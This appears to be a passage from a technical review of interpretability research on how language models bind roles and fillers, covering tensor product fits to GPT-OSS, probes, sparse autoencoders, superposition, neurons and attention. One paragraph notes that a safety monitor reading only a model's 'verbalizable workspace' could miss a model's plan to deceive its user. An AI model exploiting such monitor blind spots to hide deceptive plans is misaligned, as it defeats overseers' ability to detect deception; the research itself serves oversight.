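For full stops, the formula did far better than the 1/n! baseline in the middle layers of all seven models, but in the first layer it was sometimes no better. In the three models on which the researchers tuned the penalty on unneeded dimensions, accuracy with five withheld pairs was zero without the penalty and between 0.86 and 0.90 with it, compared with a baseline below 0.01. These results are good evidence of binding, because a single vector has to record all the words and their places.

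The next table gives the GPT-OSS results for two withheld pairs, where the baseline is 0.5. Both pairs are among those that McCoy and colleagues set aside for tuning the penalty.

| Task | Without penalty | With best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Syllogisms | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Code execution | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Passive | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Present tense | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question | 1.00 | 1.00 |

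On the pairs reserved for the final test, arithmetic was again the only task that did not clearly beat the baseline.

The baseline also makes the formula look better than it should in arithmetic. In a × b + c, swapping a and b doesn't change the answer, so someone who knew both numbers but not their order would still get it right. If the test covers both forms of expression and all pairs of positions equally, guessing the order would give the right answer about two-thirds of the time.

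One possible reason for the failure is that arithmetic offers few examples. Withholding three digits from each place leaves only seven for the fit, compared with at least 50 nouns in each noun position of the passive task. Another possible reason is that GPT-OSS represents a number differently in different places, in a way that role-filler binding can't capture. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* reports symbol-like codes for numbers in small GRUs, LSTMs and transformers, so neural networks can learn them in simpler settings. Repeating the test with a larger range of numbers would help to separate the two explanations.

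The five successes are weaker evidence of binding than the results for full stops. GPT-OSS has a separate vector for each token, and its attention mechanism uses each token's position, so the model could recover some of the word order even if the fitted vectors recorded only the words. The successes do suggest that a noun has much the same code in different positions, rather than unrelated codes for spy-as-subject and spy-as-object.

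### The argument for limitivism

McCoy and colleagues argue that these results support limitivism, the view that neural networks approximate symbol systems but don't fully become them. They reject eliminativism on the grounds that symbols aren't dispensable if a symbolic formula can replace a model's vectors and predict the effect of edits. They also reject implementationalism, because the edits worked only about 90 percent of the time and a true symbol system would respond correctly every time.

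The 10 percent of edits that failed are not decisive evidence, because some may be ordinary mistakes. GPT-OSS also gets unedited problems wrong, especially syllogisms. Other edits may have failed because the chosen roles differ slightly from the ones the model uses.

Their more direct argument uses the vectors at the full stops of complex sentences. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder reproduced 71 percent of sentences from the model's real vectors and 96 percent from the fitted ones, although it had been trained only on real ones. If errors are independent, this corresponds to getting about 97.2 and 99.7 percent of the words right in a 12-word sentence. The decoder also did better on the fitted vectors for the other models, often by a large margin.

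McCoy and colleagues explain this by saying that the real vectors contain a symbolic structure plus some noise. The decoder learns to rely on the structure, and the formula supplies the same structure without the noise. In their view, the structure must in some sense be present in the real vectors, or the decoder wouldn't have learned to use it.

However, the 96 percent could also reflect information that the formula supplies. The formula starts from the sentence itself, so it always has the right words in the right positions. Suppose the model's vector for a particular full stop has lost almost all trace of the word "polite". The formula still adds the usual contribution of "polite" in that position, at full strength, and the decoder can read it. The fitted vector then contains information that the model had lost, which McCoy and colleagues acknowledge is possible even when a fit succeeds.

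Part of the argument still holds despite this objection. Fitting by squared error pulls the formula towards the average contribution of each word in each position, which removes noise. But this helps only if the averages follow a regular pattern that the decoder can read. Formulas based on grammatical roles also start from the correct words, and they did much worse. The result therefore shows that the model's code is regular on average, but not how much of that regularity is present in any single vector.

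An implementationalist could accept the same result and say that the symbolic code is exact, but that unrelated information in the full stop's vector confuses the decoder. An eliminativist could say that the clean code exists only in the researchers' formula.

A fairer test would give a program only the real vector, not the sentence, and have it search for the words and positions whose fitted vector is closest. This is clean-up applied to a whole sentence. If the program recovered far more than 71 percent of sentences, the real vectors must have contained the information and the decoder failed to use it. A result near 71 percent would suggest that the formula had been restoring lost information, although the search itself might also have failed.

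Limitivism also implies that networks should get closer to the symbolic ideal as they approach the relevant limit, which could be in training, size or precision. McCoy and colleagues leave open which limit matters and don't measure such a trend. Pythia, one of their seven models, belongs to a family designed for studying the effects of training and scale, so researchers could use it to check whether the gap between real and fitted vectors shrinks as either increases.

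### How much the researchers supplied

McCoy and colleagues wrote the task-specific roles by hand, using what they knew about arithmetic, logic, Python and English grammar. They did this deliberately to learn how a model represents structure when they could already guess the structure. Someone studying an unfamiliar hidden state would have no such list of roles, and the method can't supply one because it only tests guesses about what the numbers mean.

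The roles are also very flexible, with 3,771 of them for the code task and 1,130 for the passive task. Even so, the formula is far from a lookup table. Each role vector has only 50 components, so 3,771 role vectors can't all be independent. The formula has about 14 million adjustable numbers per layer, but in the passive task it has to match billions of numbers from 200,000 sentences.

A more serious consequence is that "subject noun as seen from the verb" and "subject noun as seen from the object" are different roles, and their vectors need not be similar. The results are therefore better evidence for reusable words than for a single, reusable subject role. Comparing the fitted role vectors would show how similar the different versions of "subject" are.

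The fit also uses the same roles for all 25 layers. McCoy and colleagues think different layers probably hold different information, and note that the fit can succeed as long as the roles cover everything a layer contains. So the fit doesn't show at which layer GPT-OSS identifies a word as the subject.

All the inputs came from templates. In the GPT-OSS tasks, every word was a single token, and in the grammar tasks no noun, verb or adjective appeared twice in a sentence. A short conventional program could solve all six tasks perfectly, which McCoy and colleagues acknowledge is not true of most language use. Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* that symbolic systems were adequate for constrained, well-defined problems but not for the context-sensitivity of natural language. The GPT-OSS tasks are constrained, well-defined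 problems, so the results on them don't answer this argument.

Only GPT-OSS went through the full set of tests, which took more than 3,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. A later study, *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026), offers some evidence about other models. It tested Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models on sentences in which either of two people could be the one who acts. Linear probes identified the roles almost perfectly from the models' full vectors. Probes limited to the "verbalizable workspace", a small part of the vector that researchers can translate into words, did worse than probes limited to a random subspace of the same size.

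Dawlah and colleagues point out that this matters for safety monitoring, because a model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model. A monitor that reads only the workspace could miss the difference, even though the full vector contains it. The study shows that these models encode role information, but not that they encode it as a tensor product.

### Regular representations and new combinations

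Many experiments have found that neural networks cope poorly with new combinations of words and roles, including the one in which networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. One would expect a network that combines words and roles by a regular rule to do better. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* recounts how Fodor and Pylyshyn explained people's systematic behaviour by the compositional structure of their mental representations. Neural networks seem to have compositional representations too, but they don't always behave systematically.

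The withheld-pair test doesn't contradict those experiments, because it withholds pairs only from the fit. GPT-OSS was presumably trained on many sentences in which the test nouns were subjects and objects.

McCoy and colleagues use word2vec, a 2013 method that learns one vector for each word, to show how a network could have regular representations and still fail on new combinations. In a well-known example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". Later researchers questioned how reliable such patterns are, but the point holds as long as they are possible. Word2vec looks up the vector for "queen" in a table rather than calculating it from the other three. Training puts that vector in the right place because of how people use the word, so it would not have moved there if the training text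 never contained "queen".

Similarly, training might make each combination of role and filler in the data follow a common pattern without producing a rule that extends to other combinations. The analogy isn't perfect, because a transformer uses the same weights for all its inputs, so what it learns from one combination can affect others. The problem may also rarely be visible in models trained on very large amounts of text, because the data probably include most combinations of common words and grammatical positions.

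Cao and Wang's T5 models show that a network can sometimes handle a new combination of familiar grammatical structures. The models were trained to translate sentences into logical formulas. The training data for this task included passive sentences and sentences with relative clauses, but no passive sentences with a relative clause. The main model still translated every test sentence of this kind correctly. But T5 had already been trained on a large amount of ordinary text, which must have contained many such sentences, so only the task's training data lacked the combination.

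When a network does fail, an experimenter could use the role-filler formula to find out whether the problem is in how the network builds the representation or in how it uses it. The experimenter could train a network without "hedgehog" as an object, fit the formula to its states, and use the formula to construct the state for a sentence with "hedgehog" in that role. If the decoder handled the constructed state correctly but failed on the network's own state, the encoder would be at fault. If it failed on both, the decoder may never have learned to decode that combination, or the formula may have predicted the wrong state.

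## Probes, sparse autoencoders and patching derived from roles and fillers

Most researchers who study the internals of language models train probes, decompose states with sparse autoencoders, or copy part of a state from one run of the model into another, rather than fit a role-filler formula. They usually justify these methods with the linear representation hypothesis, which treats a state as a sum of concept vectors. Zhang and McCoy argue that the same methods should work if the state is a tensor product representation (TPR), and that one fitted formula can replace tools that researchers normally build separately.

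### The linear representation hypothesis

In its usual form, the hypothesis is that a state h is approximately

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m,

where a_i is a fixed direction for one feature, such as "written in French", and z_i is how strongly the input has that feature. For any one input, most of the z_i are zero.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation is the claim that features enter the state according to the formula above. Linear accessibility is the further claim that the dot product of the state with some probe vector b_i recovers z_i with little error. The small GRUs that mark position by magnitude satisfy only linear representation, because their states are sums of fixed contributions but a linear probe can't read most of the symbols.

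Neither claim covers binding. The TPR hypothesis adds a rule for it, in which the vector for cats-as-subject is W(cats ⊗ subject). Under this rule, a TPR is still a sum of feature vectors, so methods designed for such sums should work on it.

A linear probe multiplies the state by a matrix learned from labelled examples and picks the label with the highest score. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a state as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, which it usually learns without labels. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) describes the result as a short list of symbols and cites an Anthropic autoencoder with 34 million dictionary entries, one of which was often active in passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. Activation patching runs a model on two prompts, copies the state at one token and layer from one run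 into the other, and measures how much the output changes.

### All four methods on a list of three letters

Take the letters A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (−1, 0) and D = (0, −1), and the role vectors first = (1, 0, 0), second = (1, 1, 0) and third = (0, 1, 1). The roles overlap but are linearly independent. Ignoring W and b for now, the state for the list A, B, C is

A ⊗ first + B ⊗ second + C ⊗ third,

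a matrix with the rows (1, −1, −1) and (1, 1, 0).

A probe for the second letter consists of unbinding followed by clean-up. The unbinding vector for second place is (0, 1, −1), which has a dot product of 1 with the role "second" and 0 with the other two roles. Multiplying the matrix by this vector gives (0, 1), which is B. The scores against the four letters are 0 for A, 1 for B, 0 for C and −1 for D. These steps are all linear, so they can be combined into a single matrix, which is a linear probe. Probes for the other positions use the same letter vectors with a different unbinding vector.

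An autoencoder feature is one of these scores, with negative values set to zero. Four letters in three positions give 12 possible features. For the sequence A, B, C, exactly three features are active, each with strength 1: A in first place, B in second and C in third.

An analogy between lists can be expressed as a difference between bindings. The lists D, B, A and D, D, A differ only in their second letter, so subtracting the state for D, B, A from the state for D, D, A leaves (D − B) ⊗ second, a matrix with the rows (0, 0, 0) and (−2, −2, 0). Adding this matrix to the state for A, B, C gives the rows (1, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, 0), which is the state for A, D, C. The usual method takes the difference from the network's own states, which requires running the network on all three lists. With a fitted formula, one can calculate the difference and run the network only on A, B, C.

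Patching makes the same change by copying a state from another prompt. If one prompt contains A, B, C and the other A, D, C, replacing the first prompt's state with the second's changes B to D in second place and leaves the other two bindings unchanged.

In a real network, the experimenter first has to undo W, which is harder. For the networks that copied and reversed lists, W compressed 4,096 entries into 256 components, so it had no exact inverse. Zhang and McCoy used a regularised pseudoinverse, an approximate inverse that damps directions in which a small error in the state would become a large error in the result, and found that the amount of damping was crucial. In one early experiment, W was invertible in principle, but its inverse recovered the tensor product only from the formula's output and not from the network's real states, even though those states were closely correlated with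 that output. They offer no principled explanation for why the damped version works, so the derivation alone doesn't guarantee that the tools built from it will work.

### Tests on sentence vectors

The main tests used 29,645 sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from five verbs and 77 occupations that could each be subject or object. Three of the models were embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. The other three were language models, for which the tests used the last-layer vector at the full stop. Zhang and McCoy fitted a formula with the roles subject, verb and object to each model, then built an autoencoder from it with one feature for each of the 159 possible role-word pairs. The table gives the share of variance each method explained in sentences left out of the fit.

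| Model | Role-filler formula | Autoencoder built from the formula | Autoencoder trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (embedding) | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| EmbeddingGemma (embedding) | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (embedding) | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-8B (language) | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| OLMo-2-13B (language) | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (language) | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

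The constructed autoencoders average 0.96. But for the language models, they explain far more variance than the formula they came from, because they start from the model's real vector and their features can take any strength. The formula calculates the vector from the sentence alone, and each pair always contributes the same amount. Apart from the threshold at zero, encoding a state and decoding it with the pseudoinverse projects it onto the space spanned by the features. This keeps any part of the state that lies in that space, even if that part doesn't follow the role-filler pattern.

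The high scores therefore show that the language models' vectors vary mostly within about 159 of several thousand dimensions, and that the fitted formula identifies those dimensions. A comparison with 159 principal components would show how much of this success requires roles and fillers. The formula's own scores, from 0.64 to 0.74, better measure how far the state is a sum of fixed contributions. Three words determine each sentence, so the rest of the variance must come mainly from particular combinations of words or from an imperfect fit. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the fit is worse for language models because nothing trains their full-stop vectors to represent whole sentences.

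For EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-8B, the constructed probes came within two percentage points of trained probes on subject, verb and object. The largest gap was for ModernBERT's subjects, where the trained probe was 99 percent accurate and the constructed one 90 percent. In the LSTM trained to reverse lists, the constructed probe for the first symbol did better than the trained one, 76 percent against 66. Since both probes are linear, the trained one was not the best linear readout, and its low score partly reflects how it was trained.

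Analogies built from the formula matched or beat the standard ones. One likely reason is that the standard method adds up three real states, each with its own deviation from the regular pattern, while the formula-based method uses only one.

### Fixed templates and supplied roles

These results are weaker evidence for binding than they look. For the language models, the filler vectors had 256 components for only 82 different words, and the role vectors had four components for three roles. The formula could therefore give each of the 159 pairs its own unrelated vector, as it could for the networks that copied and reversed letters.

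Zhang and McCoy tested this on the embedding models by withholding seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects, then applying the formula to sentences containing at least one of these noun-role pairs. The variance explained fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 on average, so a noun's contribution in one role helps predict its contribution in the other. They didn't report this test for the three language models.

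The subject is also always the template's second word and the object always its sixth, so grammatical role can't be distinguished from position. The formula's "subject" role could simply be "second word". Other work on full stops found that, in more complex sentences, roles based on position fitted better than grammatical ones.

Finally, Zhang and McCoy supplied both the concepts and the roles, as in the GPT-OSS experiments. The comparison with ordinary autoencoders is therefore uneven, because only the constructed features were built from a list of pairs. For each feature, they measured how often it was more active on a sentence containing its assigned pair than on one without it. The constructed features scored 95 to 100 percent, and features learned without labels scored 73 to 98 percent.

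Features learned without labels can resemble role-filler pairs. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained autoencoders on Pythia-70m, a very small language model, and found features that they labelled "plural noun", "plural matrix subject" (the subject of the main clause) and "generate a plural verb". Removing these features from the vectors for a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them made it produce plural ones. The corresponding singular features had less influence, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the default. "Plural matrix subject" could be a filler bound to a role, but the autoencoder represents it as a single feature. One would have to compare it with features for plural nouns in other roles to see whether they share a part.

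### What near-identical patching scores show

The patching experiments used pairs of prompts, such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the" and the same text with "actor" in place of "linguist". The correct completion is the subject of the first sentence. Standard patching copies a vector from one run to the other. Zhang and McCoy instead used a formula fitted to each layer to calculate the difference between the two subjects, then used that difference to construct the vector they inserted.

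They patched every layer at all 14 token positions in three language models and measured how far each patch shifted the output towards the other prompt's answer. The two methods' average scores correlated at 0.9998 or higher and differed by at most 0.0014 on average. Both methods showed the subject's influence moving from its own token in early layers to the last token in late ones.

Part of this agreement doesn't require binding. Later words can't affect the vector at the subject's own token, so each layer has only 77 possible vectors there, one for each occupation, and a lookup table could produce the right patch. The match at the last token is more informative because the vector there can reflect the whole sentence. Even there, the experiment changes which word fills the subject role but doesn't move a word to a different role.

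The derivation also assumes that a model responds in an orderly way to a vector added to its state. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found exceptions using steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its state. He trained one vector that steered the model towards a different task at each of four lengths. He also trained two vectors that each steered the model towards their own task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated third.

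Hewitt optimised these vectors to have these effects, so they show how a model can respond to an added vector, but not how it normally uses its features. He acknowledges that some directions may be truly linear, but sees no reason to think vectors found by averaging states or training autoencoders are more natural than his. Either way, experimenters have to check what each edit does to the model's output.

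### Crosstalk and interference between features

The three-letter example had no crosstalk because its roles were linearly independent. A language model probably has far more features than its state has components, so the features' directions have to overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 study by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, popularized this idea, called feature superposition. They trained small autoencoders to pass many features through a few dimensions. When the features were sparse (rarely active), the autoencoders gave them overlapping directions and used a threshold to filter out the resulting errors.

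Reading feature i with its own direction gives

a_i · h = z_i (a_i · a_i) + Σ z_j (a_i · a_j),

where the sum runs over all the other features. Researchers call this sum interference, but it has the same form as crosstalk. If the directions are random unit vectors in d dimensions, its variance is Σ z_j²/d. The total squared strength of the active features thus takes the place of M, the number of stored items. Inactive features add no noise, however many there are. But features of unequal strength aren't equally readable, since one with a tenth of the usual strength also has a tenth of the usual sensitivity.

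The way capacity scales in vector-symbolic architectures carries over too. Suppose k of m possible features are active. Garg and colleagues proved that a linear readout that works for every combination of k features takes a number of dimensions that grows almost as k² log m. With nonlinear decoding, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. Vompa (2026) proved in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that about k log m dimensions suffice for a linear readout that only has to work with high probability on a given input. Thomas and colleagues found the same gap between a codebook that works for every set of symbols and one that works for a set chosen in advance.

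The gap is large in practice. States in GPT-OSS-20b have 2,880 components. If a state of that width encodes features from a set of a million, with random directions and equal strength, the crosstalk formula implies that about 20 can be active at once while a threshold of one half still classifies all million correctly 99 percent of the time. The simple construction behind the worst-case result guarantees only 3. With 40 active features, the threshold would misclassify about 11 of the million. Sparse autoencoders usually represent a state with a few dozen active features, so a real model may be close to the point where a simple readout starts to make mistakes.

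As with a random network, a better decoder can recover more features than a linear readout can. Vompa introduced an autoencoder that does this by refining its estimate of the active features in several steps. The probe vector also doesn't have to equal the feature's direction. Garg and colleagues showed that many feature directions can be strongly correlated as long as each is nearly perpendicular to the probe vectors for the others. Unbinding vectors meet this condition for overlapping roles.

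The exact numbers don't carry over to trained networks, because trained directions aren't random. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders to record which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. Words that often occur together received similar directions, so "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas", and the directions for the months formed a circle. This interference helps the autoencoder reconstruct the right words as long as the text follows the usual patterns.

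Prieto and colleagues found this arrangement mainly when the state was small or when training penalised large weights. They reason that filtering out interference requires a direction of about unit length for every feature, so the total squared weight grows with the number of features, while using the correlations requires a total that grows only with the number of dimensions. In a smaller experiment with 12 features correlated in a circle, the autoencoder reproduced the circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it placed the features in opposite pairs and relied on the threshold.

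This means that errors in decoding a hidden state will tend to be plausible. A readout may find some "Christmas" in any text about December, whether or not the word is there. Role-filler codes also have structured interference. The dot product of two bound pairs is the dot product of their fillers multiplied by that of their roles, so if the roles overlap, two pairs interfere most when their fillers are similar. Reading the object of "cats chase dogs" would then also pick up some of "cats", which fills the subject role.

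Researchers don't know the true features in a trained language model, how many there are or how many are active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, points out that researchers must hypothesize which properties of the input the activations represent before they can apply its definitions to such a model. The capacity formulas can then estimate the interference among the hypothesized features, but can't show that the hypothesis is correct.

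### Whether neurons mix unrelated concepts

Each layer of a transformer contains neurons. Each neuron computes a number, multiplies it by a fixed vector and adds the result to the token's state, known as the residual stream. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was feature superposition.

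In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers, including himself, had misread this evidence. When he and others first studied the image model InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. After later improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, he could easily interpret 99 to 100 percent of them. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car, instead of neurons that combined unrelated categories.

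Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7 percent have two related jobs. He argues that many apparent mixtures come from a neuron extending its original job during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He calls the 90 percent figure a rough guide because it depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as a single job.

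In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (Anthropic, 2026) examined what neurons add to the state as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated but the output is the same, so a low rate of mixed outputs is compatible with the older observation that neurons respond to unrelated inputs.

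Other evidence concerns how many neurons a model needs at a time. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that sends each token to a few "expert" groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. The paper also acknowledges that some neurons do combine unrelated concepts.

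In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 percent limit to 23 models. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron has a clear meaning, a complete account of one token in the largest model would involve hundreds of thousands of them.

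These findings are compatible with superposition in the residual stream. The largest Gemma 3 model has a residual stream of 5,376 components, so the vectors that 286,000 neurons add to it can't all be linearly independent. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Computing with superposed features is possible in theory. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes constructions in which a network of width d emulates much wider circuits by correcting errors between steps. Linsefors thinks such correction is probably not worthwhile in a real model.

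Researchers fitted role-filler formulas to vectors from the residual stream of language models, so interpretable neurons don't contradict those fits, but they don't explain binding either. A neuron that adds "John" to the state may do so whether John is the subject or the object, in which case some other part of the model has to record the role. Or it may be active only when John is the subject, which would make it a detector for one role-filler pair. Comparing the neuron's activity on "John saw Mary" and "Mary saw John" could distinguish these cases, which counting the concepts per neuron can't do.

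## Whether attention carries out binding

A role-filler formula describes the vectors in a transformer but not the operations that produce them. A standard transformer has no step designed to multiply a role vector by a filler vector. But its attention layers control which tokens exchange information, so several researchers have looked for binding there.

*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) proposes that attention works like an approximate VSA. In this account, queries and keys are the roles, values are the fillers, and the attention weights carry out a "soft" unbinding. The residual stream superposes the results. Rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, serve as permutation. The paper reports no experiments, so the parts of the proposal that aren't true by definition need testing.

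### Identities and analogies

Leaving out a scaling constant, an attention head computes

output = Σ α_j v_j, with α_j = e^(q · k_j) / Σ e^(q · k_l),

where q is the current token's query and the sums run over the tokens so far.

The proposal's description of superposition is exact, because every layer adds its output to the residual stream. Its description of unbinding is exact for linear attention, whose state is a sum of outer products. A softmax layer never forms that sum, because it keeps every key and value separately.

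Softmax attention can still be written as unbinding. The exponential e^(q · k) equals 1 + q · k + (q · k)²/2 + …, and each power of a dot product is itself a dot product of longer vectors. So e^(q · k) = φ(q) · φ(k) for some function φ whose outputs are infinitely long. Apart from the division that makes the weights add up to 1, the output is then

(Σ v_j ⊗ φ(k_j)) φ(q),

which is a TPR queried with a role. But this identity holds for every softmax head, whatever it has learned, so it can't be evidence that a trained model represents roles.

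The softmax can reduce crosstalk. In the earlier example, linear attention returned Paris plus 0.3 times Tokyo, because the keys for France and Japan had a dot product of 0.3. If a softmax head multiplies its scores by 10, the weights are in the ratio e^10 to e^3, and the output is 99.9 percent Paris. With the same scaling and random unit keys of 128 components, it would take about 15,000 other pairs to take half the weight. A VSA cleans up the filler after unbinding, whereas the softmax cleans up the match between roles before the filler is retrieved. However, softmax attention needs a memory that grows with the input.

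The analogy treats keys as roles and values as fillers. However, a head computes both from the same token vector, so a key can also encode a word's identity and a value can encode its grammatical role. Dhayalkar acknowledges that trained keys overlap, attention is often spread over many tokens, and one head may serve several functions. The comparison with permutation is also incomplete, because rotary embeddings rotate queries and keys but not values, so the content a head copies is not marked with its position.

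The paper also describes the attention weights as both binding coefficients and the unbinding operator. In a VSA, binding and unbinding are separate steps, the first for writing pairs and the second for reading them. If attention only reads, something else must have written the pairs.

Attention can in fact write them. Before a head adds a value to the residual stream, it multiplies it by an output matrix, so the whole head adds M x_j, where x_j is the vector of the token it attends to and M is fixed. If one head always attends to the previous word and another to the subject of the sentence, the current token's vector becomes

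x + M₁ x_previous + M₂ x_subject.

The random recurrent network marks position with a matrix in the same way. The sum over heads is a linearly transformed tensor product representation (TPR) in which each head supplies one role. A transformer can therefore build states that fit a role-filler formula without multiplying role and filler vectors together.

Dhayalkar suggests three kinds of test for trained models. An experimenter could insert artificial role-filler pairs and check whether a probe given the role recovers the filler, measure how recovery declines as pairs are added or made more similar, or fit known VSA operations to what a head does. He also predicts that models with more VSA-like heads will reason more consistently. That prediction is riskier than the proposal, because it could be false even if every head can be described in role-filler terms.

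### The weights of GPT-2

Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, looked for VSA operations in the weights of the smallest GPT-2 model. They took nearly perpendicular vectors as one sign of these operations. To check for them, they multiplied matrices by their transposes, which gives the dot products between rows. For the word embeddings, the attention matrices and the output weights of the neurons, the dot products between different rows were close to zero.

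The other sign they looked for was "bundling", another name for superposition. If a neuron detects any of several words, its input weights should resemble the sum of those words' embeddings. For each neuron, they searched for a set of embeddings whose unweighted sum pointed in nearly the same direction as its input weights. In later layers, they also searched over the vectors that earlier heads and neurons write to the residual stream.

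In the first layer, more than 80 percent of neurons reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and more than 95 percent reached 0.3. In the middle layers, 30 to 50 percent reached 0.3. The sum's share of a weight vector's squared length is the square of the cosine, so a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to only 25 percent and a cosine of 0.3 to only 9 percent.

Chance could produce much of this. GPT-2 small has about 50,000 word embeddings with 768 components each. If these and a neuron's weights were all random directions, the sum of the ten embeddings that best matched the weights would have a cosine of about 0.4 with them, and the sum of the best forty would have a cosine of about 0.6. The chance level for the actual search may be lower, because real embeddings cluster and the search had extra restrictions. But Knittel and colleagues report no baseline with random or shuffled weights.

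The word lists are more convincing. One neuron's list begins with "remarked", "commented", "complained" and "said", and another consists mostly of first names. Random weights would not produce lists of related words. The one causal test was on a middle-layer neuron that seemed to promote the word "to" after words such as "relation". Switching it off lowered the score for "to" after "In relation" but not after "I was listening".

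The evidence above concerns superposition. The evidence for binding is that the attention matrices have nearly perpendicular rows, so they can act as reversible markers. Random matrices of this size have the same property, so an untrained GPT-2 would probably have it too. A better test would be to look for a head that marks a word with its matrix and a later head that undoes the marking and uses the word. Knittel and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

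### Tags that link a name to a country

Experiments on how models keep facts about different people apart give better evidence about binding, because they change the model's vectors and check its answers. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt gave LLaMA-30b short texts in which Alice lived in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lived in.

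Their hypothesis was that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID vector, to each name and each country:

vector for the k-th name = name + e_k

vector for the k-th country = country + a_k

To answer a question about Bob, the model would find the country whose tag matches Bob's. The e and a tags can be different vectors, as long as the model can match them.

The first test replaced the vectors for one country with those from another text. The model then answered as though the person lived in the new country. The second test made the model treat the two countries, or the two names, as if they had exchanged places in the text. Answers hardly changed, so the pairing did not depend on the words' positions.

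In the most direct test, Feng and Steinhardt swapped only the tags. They estimated a₁ − a₀ by averaging over 500 texts, then added it to the first country's representation and subtracted it from the second's. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now pair Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. The table gives the share of answers that still matched the original text.

| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
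|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the names' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Same edit to both, with random vectors | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The fourth row is the best evidence, because the second swap undoes the first. An edit that merely disrupted the model would do more damage when applied twice.

The tags also carried over between tasks. With three people per text, tags estimated on the same task gave 88 percent accuracy. Tags from a task that listed all the names before all the countries gave 87 percent, and tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 percent. Chance was 33 percent. Swaps worked better in larger models. But a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model didn't use this mechanism in a multiple-choice task. It stored the answer's label together with its text at the end of the option, so no tag was needed to connect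 them.

The model adds the tag to the name instead of multiplying the two, so this is not binding in the VSA sense. If the model summed everything into one vector, the pairing would be lost, because (Alice + e₀) + (Bob + e₁) equals (Alice + e₁) + (Bob + e₀). Addition is enough here because Alice and Bob have separate token vectors. Keeping vectors in separate columns is equivalent to binding each one to its own perpendicular role, so the transformer's layout serves the same purpose as multiplication in a VSA.

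*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) later examined what the tags contain. It notes that in texts like these, a pair's tag can't be distinguished from its place in the order of mention. It found a subspace that mainly encodes this order and plays a crucial part in matching entities to attributes. The abstract tags may therefore be a simple count of the people mentioned (first, second and so on).

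### What changes with twenty pairs

A count works well for two or three pairs but poorly for longer lists, as Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms*. They studied nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to 20 groups of associated words. Their method copies the vector at the last token of one prompt into another, just before the model looks up the answer. They designed the prompts so that different mechanisms would produce different answers:

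- The receiving prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves.
- The source prompt pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves.

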